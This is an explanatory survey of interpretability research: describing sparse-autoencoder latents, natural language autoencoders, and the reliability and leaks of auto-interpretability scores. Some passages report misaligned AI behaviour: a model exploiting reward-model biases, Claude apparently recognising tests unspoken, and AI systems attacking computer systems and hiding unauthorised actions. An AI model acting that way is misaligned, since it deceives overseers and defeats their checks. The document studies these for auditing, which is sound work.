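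Output-based descriptions are meant to fill this gap. In 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the describing model a list of the tokens that a latent promotes. The resulting descriptions captured the latent's effect on the output better than descriptions based on highlighted passages, and combining both kinds of evidence worked best. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) likewise choose neurons for safety work by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output.

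Liu and Deng go further and do without passages altogether. They compare a latent's encoder weights with the list of numbers that the model has for each token it reads, and the latent's direction with the list for each token it can predict. Apart from a normalising step, this gives two scores for every token in the vocabulary:

input score = encoder weights · the token's input numbers

output score = the latent's direction · the token's output numbers

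The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. In a made-up model with two dimensions, let "San" be (0.9, 0.1) and "Francisco" be (0.2, 0.8), for both reading and predicting. A latent with encoder weights (1, 0) and direction (0, 1) then has these scores:

| Token | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| San | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Francisco | 0.2 | 0.8 |

One latent in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top output tokens, which makes it easy to name. Another has "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". To find such latents without reading every list, Liu and Deng apply three tests. A latent's top ten tokens must have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its effect must fall mostly on a few tokens. When the tests were applied to output scores, on average about 24% of the latents for Gemma 2 2B and 26% of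 those for Gemma 2 9B passed all three.

Those percentages depend on the thresholds, which the researchers set at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. About half the latents in that layer therefore pass each test, whatever they are like. The first test also favours latents that promote several spellings of one word, so a latent that made the model more sarcastic would almost certainly fail it.

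The differences between layers are more reliable, because the pattern for output scores hardly changed when Liu and Deng moved the thresholds. In the Gemma models, more latents passed in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any early latents passed on output, but over half did in the last layer. On input, a very high share passed in the first layers and almost none after the first third of the model. Gemma, unlike Llama, uses the same numbers for reading and predicting a token, and its latents' encoder weights mostly resemble their directions, so its two lists tend to agree.

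So a description based on input may suit an early latent in Llama but fail to capture what a late one does. In the middle of the network, neither list helps much for most latents. This is awkward because Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet expecting to find abstract features there. According to Liu and Deng, latents in the middle are also the most involved in attention. A latent can change which earlier words the next layer draws information from without promoting any particular word, and a list of tokens can't show that.

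Liu and Deng also switched off latents that had passed their output tests and measured the change in the score of each one's top token. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for control latents that fired at the same position. Even a change of 0.8 roughly doubles or halves a token's odds. This shows that the later layers don't cancel the effect. But the researchers had selected these latents because their directions point towards particular tokens, so removing them was bound to affect those tokens more, which makes the size of the gap less surprising.

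### Describing a whole activation in sentences

These methods all name one unit at a time, so the quality of the units limits the quality of the names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole activation in ordinary sentences instead of naming units.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* receives only those paragraphs and outputs an estimate of the original activation. As with an SAE, training rewards accurate reconstruction, but the information must pass through fewer than 500 tokens of text instead of a sparse code.

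The reconstructor is trained in the usual way, by small adjustments that bring its output closer to the target. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, because its output is words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and a description gets a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the third and less likely to write ones like the first.

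This reward does not require the text to make sense to a person. In some early runs, the verbaliser's output turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of many passages written by Claude Opus 4.5. They told Opus to describe what a language model reading the passage must be "thinking about". During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from its starting point.

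After this preparation, the autoencoders explained 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised that to 60–80%. The researchers then checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

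Editing a description can also change what the model does. Given the first line of a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the second line with "rabbit", and rabbits appeared in the verbaliser's description before the second line had begun. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When this change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

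That edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt said that Claude Opus 4.6 would earn a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, even though the edit didn't mention any answer. However, small changes to the prompt could alter the original behaviour.

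### Invented details

The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

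This is partly because a false detail can help the reconstructor. The name of the wrong Korean chronicle conveys "Korean", "historical" and "official record" in a few words. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstructions more than deleting false ones, but among the false claims, deleting those related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. The training rewards a description for pointing to the right region of activation space, even if some of its details are false.

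Researchers most want claims about what the model is considering, but these are not as easy to check as claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. This flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own writing. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Making the test questions more realistic generally lowered the rate and never raised it. The descriptions therefore probably track something about testing, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

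The verbaliser can also find a general concept that an SAE misses. The researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training included invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned to exploit those biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. An SAE trained on general text had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for exploiting a known bias. The descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, also trained on general text, mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes the made-up study that described it.

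One weakness of that result is that the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned from the invented documents. It might have decoded the whole concept from the activation, or it might have detected only something to do with chocolate and filled in the rest from what it had learned from those documents. Either would give an auditor a lead, but only the first would show that the activation contains the concept.

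### What is lost without a fixed list

A latent's encoder takes one weighted sum of the activation and applies a threshold, so it is clear which part of the activation made the latent fire. A verbaliser is an entire language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say there is no way to tell which part of an activation led to a given statement. They also warn that the verbaliser could draw conclusions that go beyond what the activation contains.

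A fixed list also lets researchers count how often a latent fires in a million documents, check whether it fires on a new text, and test what happens when they switch off only that latent. With free text, someone has to decide whether "the user may be Russian" and "the writer isn't a native English speaker" are the same finding before counting them.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. To measure how early the model had settled on a language such as Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the descriptions for the names of languages, in effect a small fixed list. The names appeared well before the model switched languages. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

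Omissions from a description are also hard to interpret. If a description doesn't mention deception, the activation may contain nothing about it, or the verbaliser may have left it out to save space. Latents can miss cases too, as with the absorbed "short", but researchers can measure how often a particular latent misses them.

Sentences have advantages over a list. A verbaliser can write "a borough in outer south-east London, probably Bexley" even if no dictionary has a latent for Bexley. It may also be able to read information that isn't stored as directions. But it can't show how that information is arranged, so it might mention Monday without revealing that the model represents the days of the week in a circle.

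The method requires a lot of computation, which limits how widely it can be used. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens of text, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Training is also demanding. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

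On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses more on work that is likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

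Lindsey first gives reasons for urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time.

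These reasons suggest that the most pressing work doesn't need a full decomposition, though they don't rule one out. An investigator who wants to know why a model answered in Russian can use a description with some wrong details, because they can check the main idea against the training data.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe it as a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on problems that matter for safety and judging progress by experimental results.

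## Testing a description by what it predicts

To test a description, researchers usually give it to a language model, called the scorer, along with new passages. The scorer predicts where the latent fires, and the researchers compare its predictions with the recorded activations. Several scores of this kind exist, and they differ in what the scorer predicts and how researchers choose the passages.

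### Predicting how strongly a unit fires

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this approach for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on every token of some other passages. This test is called simulation. Its score is the Pearson correlation between the actual strengths *a* and the predicted strengths *p*, over all the tokens in all the passages:

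r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are the average activation and the average prediction. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they are no better than chance. Suppose a passage has the tokens "the", "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", and the neuron fires only on "Bridge", at strength 8. A prediction of 4 on "Bridge" and 0 elsewhere scores 1, because correlation ignores scale. A prediction of 5 on both "Gate" and "Bridge" and 0 elsewhere scores 0.58.

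According to OpenAI's summary of the work, over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

Simulation is expensive because the scorer must make a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that scoring 100,000 latents this way would cost at least $3,600 with a mid-priced open model. At that rate, scoring the 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $430,000, compared with about $70,000 for simpler tests.

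### Predicting whether it fires at all

A latent is inactive on nearly all text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that a good description mainly has to separate the passages that activate it from those that don't. They introduced two tests of this:

- In *detection*, the scorer reads whole passages and answers yes or no to whether each one activates the latent anywhere.
- In *fuzzing*, each passage has some marked tokens, and the scorer answers yes or no to whether the marked tokens fit the description.

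For both tests, the score can be balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of passage equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of non-activating passages rejected)

Detection and fuzzing scores can differ because fuzzing marks words in the passage, which gives the scorer extra information. Guessing gives 0.5 on either test. One latent for Gemma 2 9B fires on the word "is" in sentences like "This is needed because", and its description begins "verbs that link a subject to additional information". With the word marked, the scorer could see that it fitted the description, and the fuzzing score was 0.90. Without the marks, the description was too vague to tell which passages activated the latent, and the detection score was 0.43. A latent for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which part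 of the address the latent fired on.

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the passages that activated the latents. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

A fourth score, purity, reverses the question and asks whether strong activations occur only where the described concept is present. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, have a scorer rate whether each passage expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and they discard the "partly" cases. They then sort the passages from the strongest activation to the weakest and compute the average precision:

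purity = Σ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) × Pⱼ

*Pⱼ* is the share of the top *j* passages that contain the concept. *Rⱼ* is the share of the passages containing the concept that are in the top *j*. If the concept is in the strongest and third strongest of four passages, purity is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 0.83.

Low purity can reveal a second meaning that the description leaves out. Puri and colleagues examined published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found many with high simulation scores but low purity. The top 10% of neurons by simulation score had slightly lower purity than the whole sample. The model that wrote these descriptions had learned from examples chosen for their simulation scores, which may be why its descriptions omit other meanings.

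### Why the non-activating passages matter

Suppose a latent fires only on the Golden Gate Bridge, but its description is "bridges". A detection test uses 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't. The scorer correctly accepts all 50 activating passages, since they all mention a bridge. If the other 50 are random and one happens to be about Tower Bridge, the scorer wrongly accepts that one and rejects the other 49:

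½ × (50/50 + 49/50) = 0.99

If the 50 non-activating passages are all about other bridges, the scorer wrongly accepts every one:

½ × (50/50 + 0/50) = 0.5

The description separates the latent's passages from ordinary text almost perfectly, but it doesn't help distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from other bridges. Only near misses, such as passages about other bridges, reveal this mistake, both when writing a description and when testing one.

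The other scores don't reliably catch the mistake either. Purity would be 0.99 for the random set and 1 for the set about bridges, because every passage in the second set contains the concept. Fuzzing could also miss the mistake if the marks in non-activating passages fall on random words. The scorer can then reject a passage about Tower Bridge simply because the marked word is "was".

Simulation has the same weakness. Bills and colleagues scored each neuron on five passages that activated it strongly and five random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, consider a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description is half wrong, but the score can only show this if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a share *q* of all passages does, the chance is

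1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

which is about 0.5% if one passage in a thousand mentions 2001.

Changing the scoring formula would not solve this. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring a description. They made correct labels too narrow or too broad and checked whether the score fell. Only five methods passed, including Pearson correlation and the F1 score. But Pearson correlation failed when they calculated it on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages, as Bills and colleagues had, because that sample leaves out the passages that would show that a description is too broad.

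Published descriptions do badly when passages are harder to tell apart. In an experiment from *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people read a latent's description and two similar texts, and had to pick the one that activated the latent. With descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their descriptions, they were right for an average of 31 out of 50 latents, when guessing would give 25. With descriptions from a model trained to write them, the average was 43.67. Many of these latents can therefore be described precisely, but their published descriptions are much less precise.

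A description can also be accurate for a latent but fit many others equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 latents in 18 layers, and on average a label left about seven latents it could refer to. Some of this repetition is harmless, since two layers or two models can each have a latent for plural nouns, and the experts had labelled many latents to do with grammar. But some of the "plural nouns" latents had notes restricting them to algebra or scientific text, and the label leaves out that restriction.

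### Well-described neurons that have little effect

A high score shows at most that a description predicts when a unit fires. Huang and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring descriptions from Bills and colleagues also described what the neurons do. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8.

One study tested neuron descriptions with high simulation scores on a fairer set of sentences, which included many examples of whatever each description named. The neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the cases in which the neurons fired, for an F1 score of 0.56. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these neurons, a higher simulation score did not go with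 a higher F1 score.

Huang and colleagues measured the neurons' effects using tasks that GPT-2 XL always got right, such as naming a country's capital. They ran the model on one country, then copied the values of selected neurons into a run on another country. If the model relied on those neurons to identify the country, its answer should have changed to the first country's capital.

For most tasks, neurons chosen for their descriptions changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. The layers therefore contained neurons that mattered for the task, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which ones.

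This 2023 test examined GPT-4's descriptions of neurons, and even the effective groups contained hundreds of neurons. A single neuron may correctly signal "locations" but be too weak to change an answer. The result doesn't necessarily apply to SAE latents, some of which have strong effects that match their names, such as the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

A description can predict when a latent activates without predicting how the latent affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues scored some descriptions by how well they predicted what changed in the output when a latent was turned up. For latents in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, these scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which measure how well a description predicts activation. One latent made the model write words about reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description.

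### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

When a description scores badly, the latent may have no clear meaning, or the describing model may have missed it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) separates these possibilities with a test that needs no description, called intruder detection. An evaluator reads five short passages. Four activate the latent about equally strongly, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The score is the share of rounds in which the evaluator picks out the intruder, which would be 20% by guessing.

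The two researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the other four passages were among those that activated the latent most strongly. Their accuracy was over 80% for about a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, higher than the agreement Paulo and colleagues found for fuzzing, though in that study the people and the model did slightly different tasks. The human scores tended to be higher than Claude's, so Claude wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see. Smaller models agreed with people less, and the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.64.

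Paulo and Belrose also changed the test so that all five passages activated the latent, with the intruder doing so at a different strength. When four passages were among the strongest and the intruder was among the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. So the passages often change in some recognisable way as the activation weakens, which would not happen if latents recorded only whether a concept was present.

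A high intruder score shows that the passages have something recognisable in common, but it doesn't determine what that pattern should be called. If four passages are about the Golden Gate Bridge and the fifth is a recipe, the recipe is easy to pick out whether the right name is "bridges" or "Golden Gate Bridge". A latent that responds to a single word would also score high, even in a model with random weights.

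### How much the set-up changes the scores

Researchers often compare two kinds of SAE by the average score of their descriptions. This only works if the scores depend more on the latents than on incidental choices in the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked this with about 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B. They changed one of four things at a time:

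- the corpus (a general collection of text, web pages, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the random sample of activating passages used to write and test the description
- the model that wrote the description
- the wording, by paraphrasing the description without changing its meaning

They measured whether each latent kept its score with the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

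The variance within a latent is how much its score changes when the set-up changes. A reliability of 1 means every latent gets the same score each time, and a value near 0 means the scores give almost no lasting information about individual latents. Estimates can be slightly negative. Van der Ben and colleagues call anything under 0.5 poor. The table gives the figure for Pythia first, then Apertus.

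| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Sample | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection was the most reliable score overall and fuzzing the least. Rewording a description without changing its meaning should not change its score, but the reliability of fuzzing was only about 0.25 when the wording changed. This is in tension with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings. Fuzzing was more reliable than the other scores when the sample changed, but its reliability was still poor.

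Low agreement between scores from different corpora can have an innocent explanation, because a latent for Python code may be hard to describe from Wikipedia. But scores also disagreed between the two general collections of text, where that explanation doesn't work. Changing the sample should make no difference, yet with a new sample, the ten latents that scored highest on simulation, detection or purity overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random sets of ten would. Choosing latents to study by their scores from a single sample is therefore almost the same as choosing at random.

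For every score and both models, the four choices together accounted for more of the variance than the kind of SAE did. For simulation with Pythia, the sample alone accounted for 59% and the kind of SAE for less than 7%. The kind of SAE had its largest share, 11%, for detection with Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

This is a stronger argument against trusting the scores of single latents than against comparing whole dictionaries. Each detection score came from at most ten activating passages and ten random ones, so it was bound to be noisy, but much of that noise cancels in an average over 250 latents. For Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora. The average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, however, and averaging over more latents would not remove that variation. Two papers that use different corpora could easily report a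 gap that large between equally good SAEs.

The choice of score can also affect how much two SAEs appear to differ. For Pythia, the Matryoshka and standard SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

### Scoring a description without reading it

Repeating a test under different conditions won't reveal a flaw that is present every time. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such flaws by writing simple rules that ignore both the description and the text. One rule only counts the marked tokens in a fuzzing test. On 1,001 stored tests from Neuronpedia, covering 500 latents for GPT-2 Small, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

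Counting the marks works because the program that built the tests marked the two kinds of passage differently. In an activating passage, it marked the tokens on which the latent fired at 30% or more of its maximum for that passage. In a non-activating passage, it marked *n* random tokens, where *n* was the average number of tokens on which the latent fired at all in the activating passages, rounded up. Since latents also fire weakly on some tokens, the non-activating passages usually got more marks, averaging 3.6 compared with 1.9.

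Suppose a latent always fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" with strengths of 1, 2 and 10. Only "Bridge" is above 30% of the maximum, so every activating passage has one mark. But the latent fires on three tokens, so *n* is 3 and every non-activating passage has three marks. Someone could classify every passage correctly by rejecting those with exactly three marks, without knowing what the latent responds to.

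Chen also found that the position of a token or passage can leak the answer. Neuronpedia's stored passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the activating ones the latent fires most strongly on the ninth token, because the program cut the passage around that token. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gives an average simulation score of 0.73. In the simulation tests that Bills and colleagues released, the five most strongly activating passages come first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for every token in the others scored 0.227 on 400 neurons. GPT-4 scored 0.160 using the descriptions, although it hadn't seen the passages in that order.

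The counting result has several limits. Chen gave the rule the value of *n*, which the scorers didn't know. A rule that wasn't given *n* and compared the number of marks across all the passages in a test reached 0.902 on 500 new latents, against 0.844 for the language models. On a much smaller set of tests for Gemma 2 2B, the comparison was inconclusive. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. The reconstruction reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 tests checked.

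A scorer that could count marks may not do so. Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of passage had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's accuracy dropped to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001, so Llama's results didn't come from counting. The other scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was no longer available and couldn't be retested. It had accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, so it may have used the position of the marks.

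The leaks also haven't overturned any published ranking. Paulo and colleagues reported that a larger dictionary for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than a smaller one, and matching the marks changed that gap by only 0.004. Chen found no evidence that the position cue reordered latents, but says the test might have missed a real effect.

Descriptions help predict activations even when the leaks are removed. For 49 of the latents, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in the passage. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, had an average simulation score of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions between latents. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Always predicting the middle token scored 0.003. Almost none of Jev's score with the real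 descriptions comes from the way the test was built, though a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation in the activations unexplained.

### Controls

Chen proposes a minimum standard for counting a score as evidence about a description. On the same passages, the scorer must beat the best rule that ignores descriptions when it is given the real description, but not when it is given a shuffled one. The language models' scores on Neuronpedia's stored tests fail this standard, even though Llama seems not to have used the leaks in those tests. To remove the leaks, Chen recommends cutting passages at random positions and marking both kinds of passage in the same way.

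For simulation, Chen also recommends reporting how much of the score comes from predicting differences *within* passages. A scorer can do fairly well by predicting which passages activate a unit, even if it can't predict which tokens do. Using only the true average activation of each passage would have scored 0.288 on the 400 neurons, well above GPT-4's 0.160. In Jev's test on web text, predicting differences within passages contributed 0.285 of the 0.331.

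Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several random samples before comparing SAEs. They suggest treating the scores with caution if reliability is below 0.5, or if the top latents from two samples overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Papers should also name the corpus and the describing model, and say how they chose the passages. Comparing descriptions can't replace repeating the test, because descriptions from different samples looked very similar even when their scores differed widely.

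These controls make a score more trustworthy, but the description "bridges" could pass them all if none of the passages were about other bridges. McCann proposes comparing each latent with the ones that fire on the most similar text. For each neighbour, the scorer reads one passage that activates only the latent and one that activates only the neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer rates the latent's passage as more likely to fit the description. If another latent fires on Tower Bridge, "bridges" fits both passages and scores about 0.5 on that comparison, while "the Golden Gate Bridge" can score 1. McCann hasn't run the test and estimates that it would take about 32 times as many calls to the scorer as detection does. The test also ignores how strongly a latent fires, which Zhang and Wang's DAME score takes into account.

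## Measuring how well features match human concepts

Researchers can also start from the concept instead of the latent. They take a concept that people have labelled in a collection of texts or pictures and look for the latent whose firing best matches the labels. Nobody has to write a description of the latent, so its wording can't affect the result. But this only works for concepts that someone thought to label.

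Network Dissection, a method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2017, works this way. People had outlined objects, parts and textures in a large set of pictures, and the researchers compared these outlines with the areas where each neuron fired strongly. Their score is called intersection over union:

overlap = area in both / area in at least one

For text, one can count passages instead of measuring areas. Studies of SAEs often use the F1 score, which equals 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap) and so ranks matches in the same order as overlap does.

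### When one concept has several latents

The simplest way to match concepts with latents is to assign each concept the latent with the highest F1 score. This can give a poor match when the dictionary has split the concept between latents. Suppose a concept occurs in 100 of 1,000 texts. Latent A fires on 50 of those 100 and nowhere else, while latent B fires on 40 of the other 50 and on 10 texts without the concept.

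| Unit | Right texts | Wrong texts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Latent B | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| A or B | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

One-to-one matching gives this dictionary 0.67 for the concept, although two of its latents together capture nearly all of it.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) therefore match each concept with a small group of latents, and count the group as active if any member fires. They build the group one latent at a time. After choosing the best match, they set aside the examples it covers and look for the latent that best matches the rest. They stop when adding another latent no longer improves the group's F1 score, or when the group reaches a fixed size, usually three.

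Choosing the latents with the highest individual scores wouldn't work as well. Suppose latent C fires on 45 of the texts that A covers and nowhere else. Its F1 score is 0.62, higher than B's, but A and C together still score only 0.67. Once the texts that A covers are set aside, C matches none of the remaining texts, so B is the obvious choice.

A wrong text also does more harm than a missing one, because later latents can supply missing texts but can't remove wrong ones. Klotz and colleagues generally got the best results by choosing each latent with a version of F1 that gives precision more weight:

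F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Suppose latent D fires on 80 of the right texts and 40 wrong ones. Its F1 score is 0.73, which is higher than A's, so the search would pick D first. But any group that includes D fires on at least 40 wrong texts and can't score above 0.83. On F0.5, A scores 0.83 and D scores 0.69, so the search picks A first and can reach 0.90.

### Allowing for lucky matches

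A bigger dictionary is more likely to match a concept by chance. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues run the same matching on an SAE with random weights and subtract its score.

They tested this on SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents for two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. The images came from CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes such as a striped breast, and COCO, which shows everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. The random SAE's score rose steadily with dictionary size for both models and both datasets, so without the correction larger dictionaries would have looked better than they were.

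After the correction, groups of latents still matched the labels better than single latents for every kind of SAE. The scores depended heavily on how the groups were chosen. With one SAE for COCO, groups of up to ten latents scored 0.34 when the researchers built them step by step, and 0.08 when they took the ten best individual matches.

All the SAEs fell well short of linear probes trained on the same labels, so small groups of latents missed some of the activations' information about the attributes. Larger groups can recover more, but a concept that takes ten latents to recover has no useful name in the dictionary. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents for each bird attribute, half the attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten.

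### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent can match a label because it tracks something that usually appears with the labeled concept. In one of the SAEs for COCO, the latent that best matched "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis-related pictures, one of which showed no ball, so "tennis" would probably be a better name for it.

To separate the two, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute. They might change a bird's breast from solid to spotted, or remove the umbrella from a street scene. If the group of latents matched to "spotted" really tracks spots, it should switch on, and the group for "solid" should switch off. The score is:

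score = average change in the added attribute's group − average change in the removed attribute's group

A group that switches on counts as +1, and one that switches off counts as −1. In a made-up case, the group for the added attribute switches on in 60% of pairs and off in 10%, for an average change of 0.5. The group for the removed attribute switches off in 40% and on in 10%, for an average change of −0.3. The score is then 0.8 out of a possible 2. For COCO, where the researchers only removed objects, the maximum is 1.

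SAEs with random weights scored almost zero on this test. Among trained SAEs for CLIP, larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but scored worse on the edited pictures. The clearest case was the top-k SAE on bird photographs. Its matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, while its score on the edited pictures peaked much earlier and then dropped sharply. On COCO, three of the four kinds of SAE eventually scored worse on the edited pictures as they grew. The fourth, the Matryoshka SAE, kept improving up to 2,048 latents but scored lower overall. The pattern was weaker for DINOv2.

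Matching scores predicted response scores fairly well on the bird photographs but not on COCO. Across the SAEs for COCO, the two scores were almost uncorrelated when each concept had a group of latents, and negatively correlated when each had only one.

The edits were imperfect. When the researchers rechecked a sample of the bird pairs that had passed their automatic filter, they rejected about one in ten. Latents matched to attributes that should have stayed the same also switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. Klotz and colleagues regard these rates as low, but 21% is high for someone who wants to use the latents as detectors. Random switching in both directions would cancel out in the score.

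### From pictures to text

These experiments all used vision models, but the matching method and the correction for chance should carry over to text, because they need only a table of each input's labels and which latents fired on it. The vision SAEs had one activation per latent for each picture, whereas a language model has one for each token, so researchers must also decide whether a latent that fires on a single word of a long passage counts as firing on the passage.

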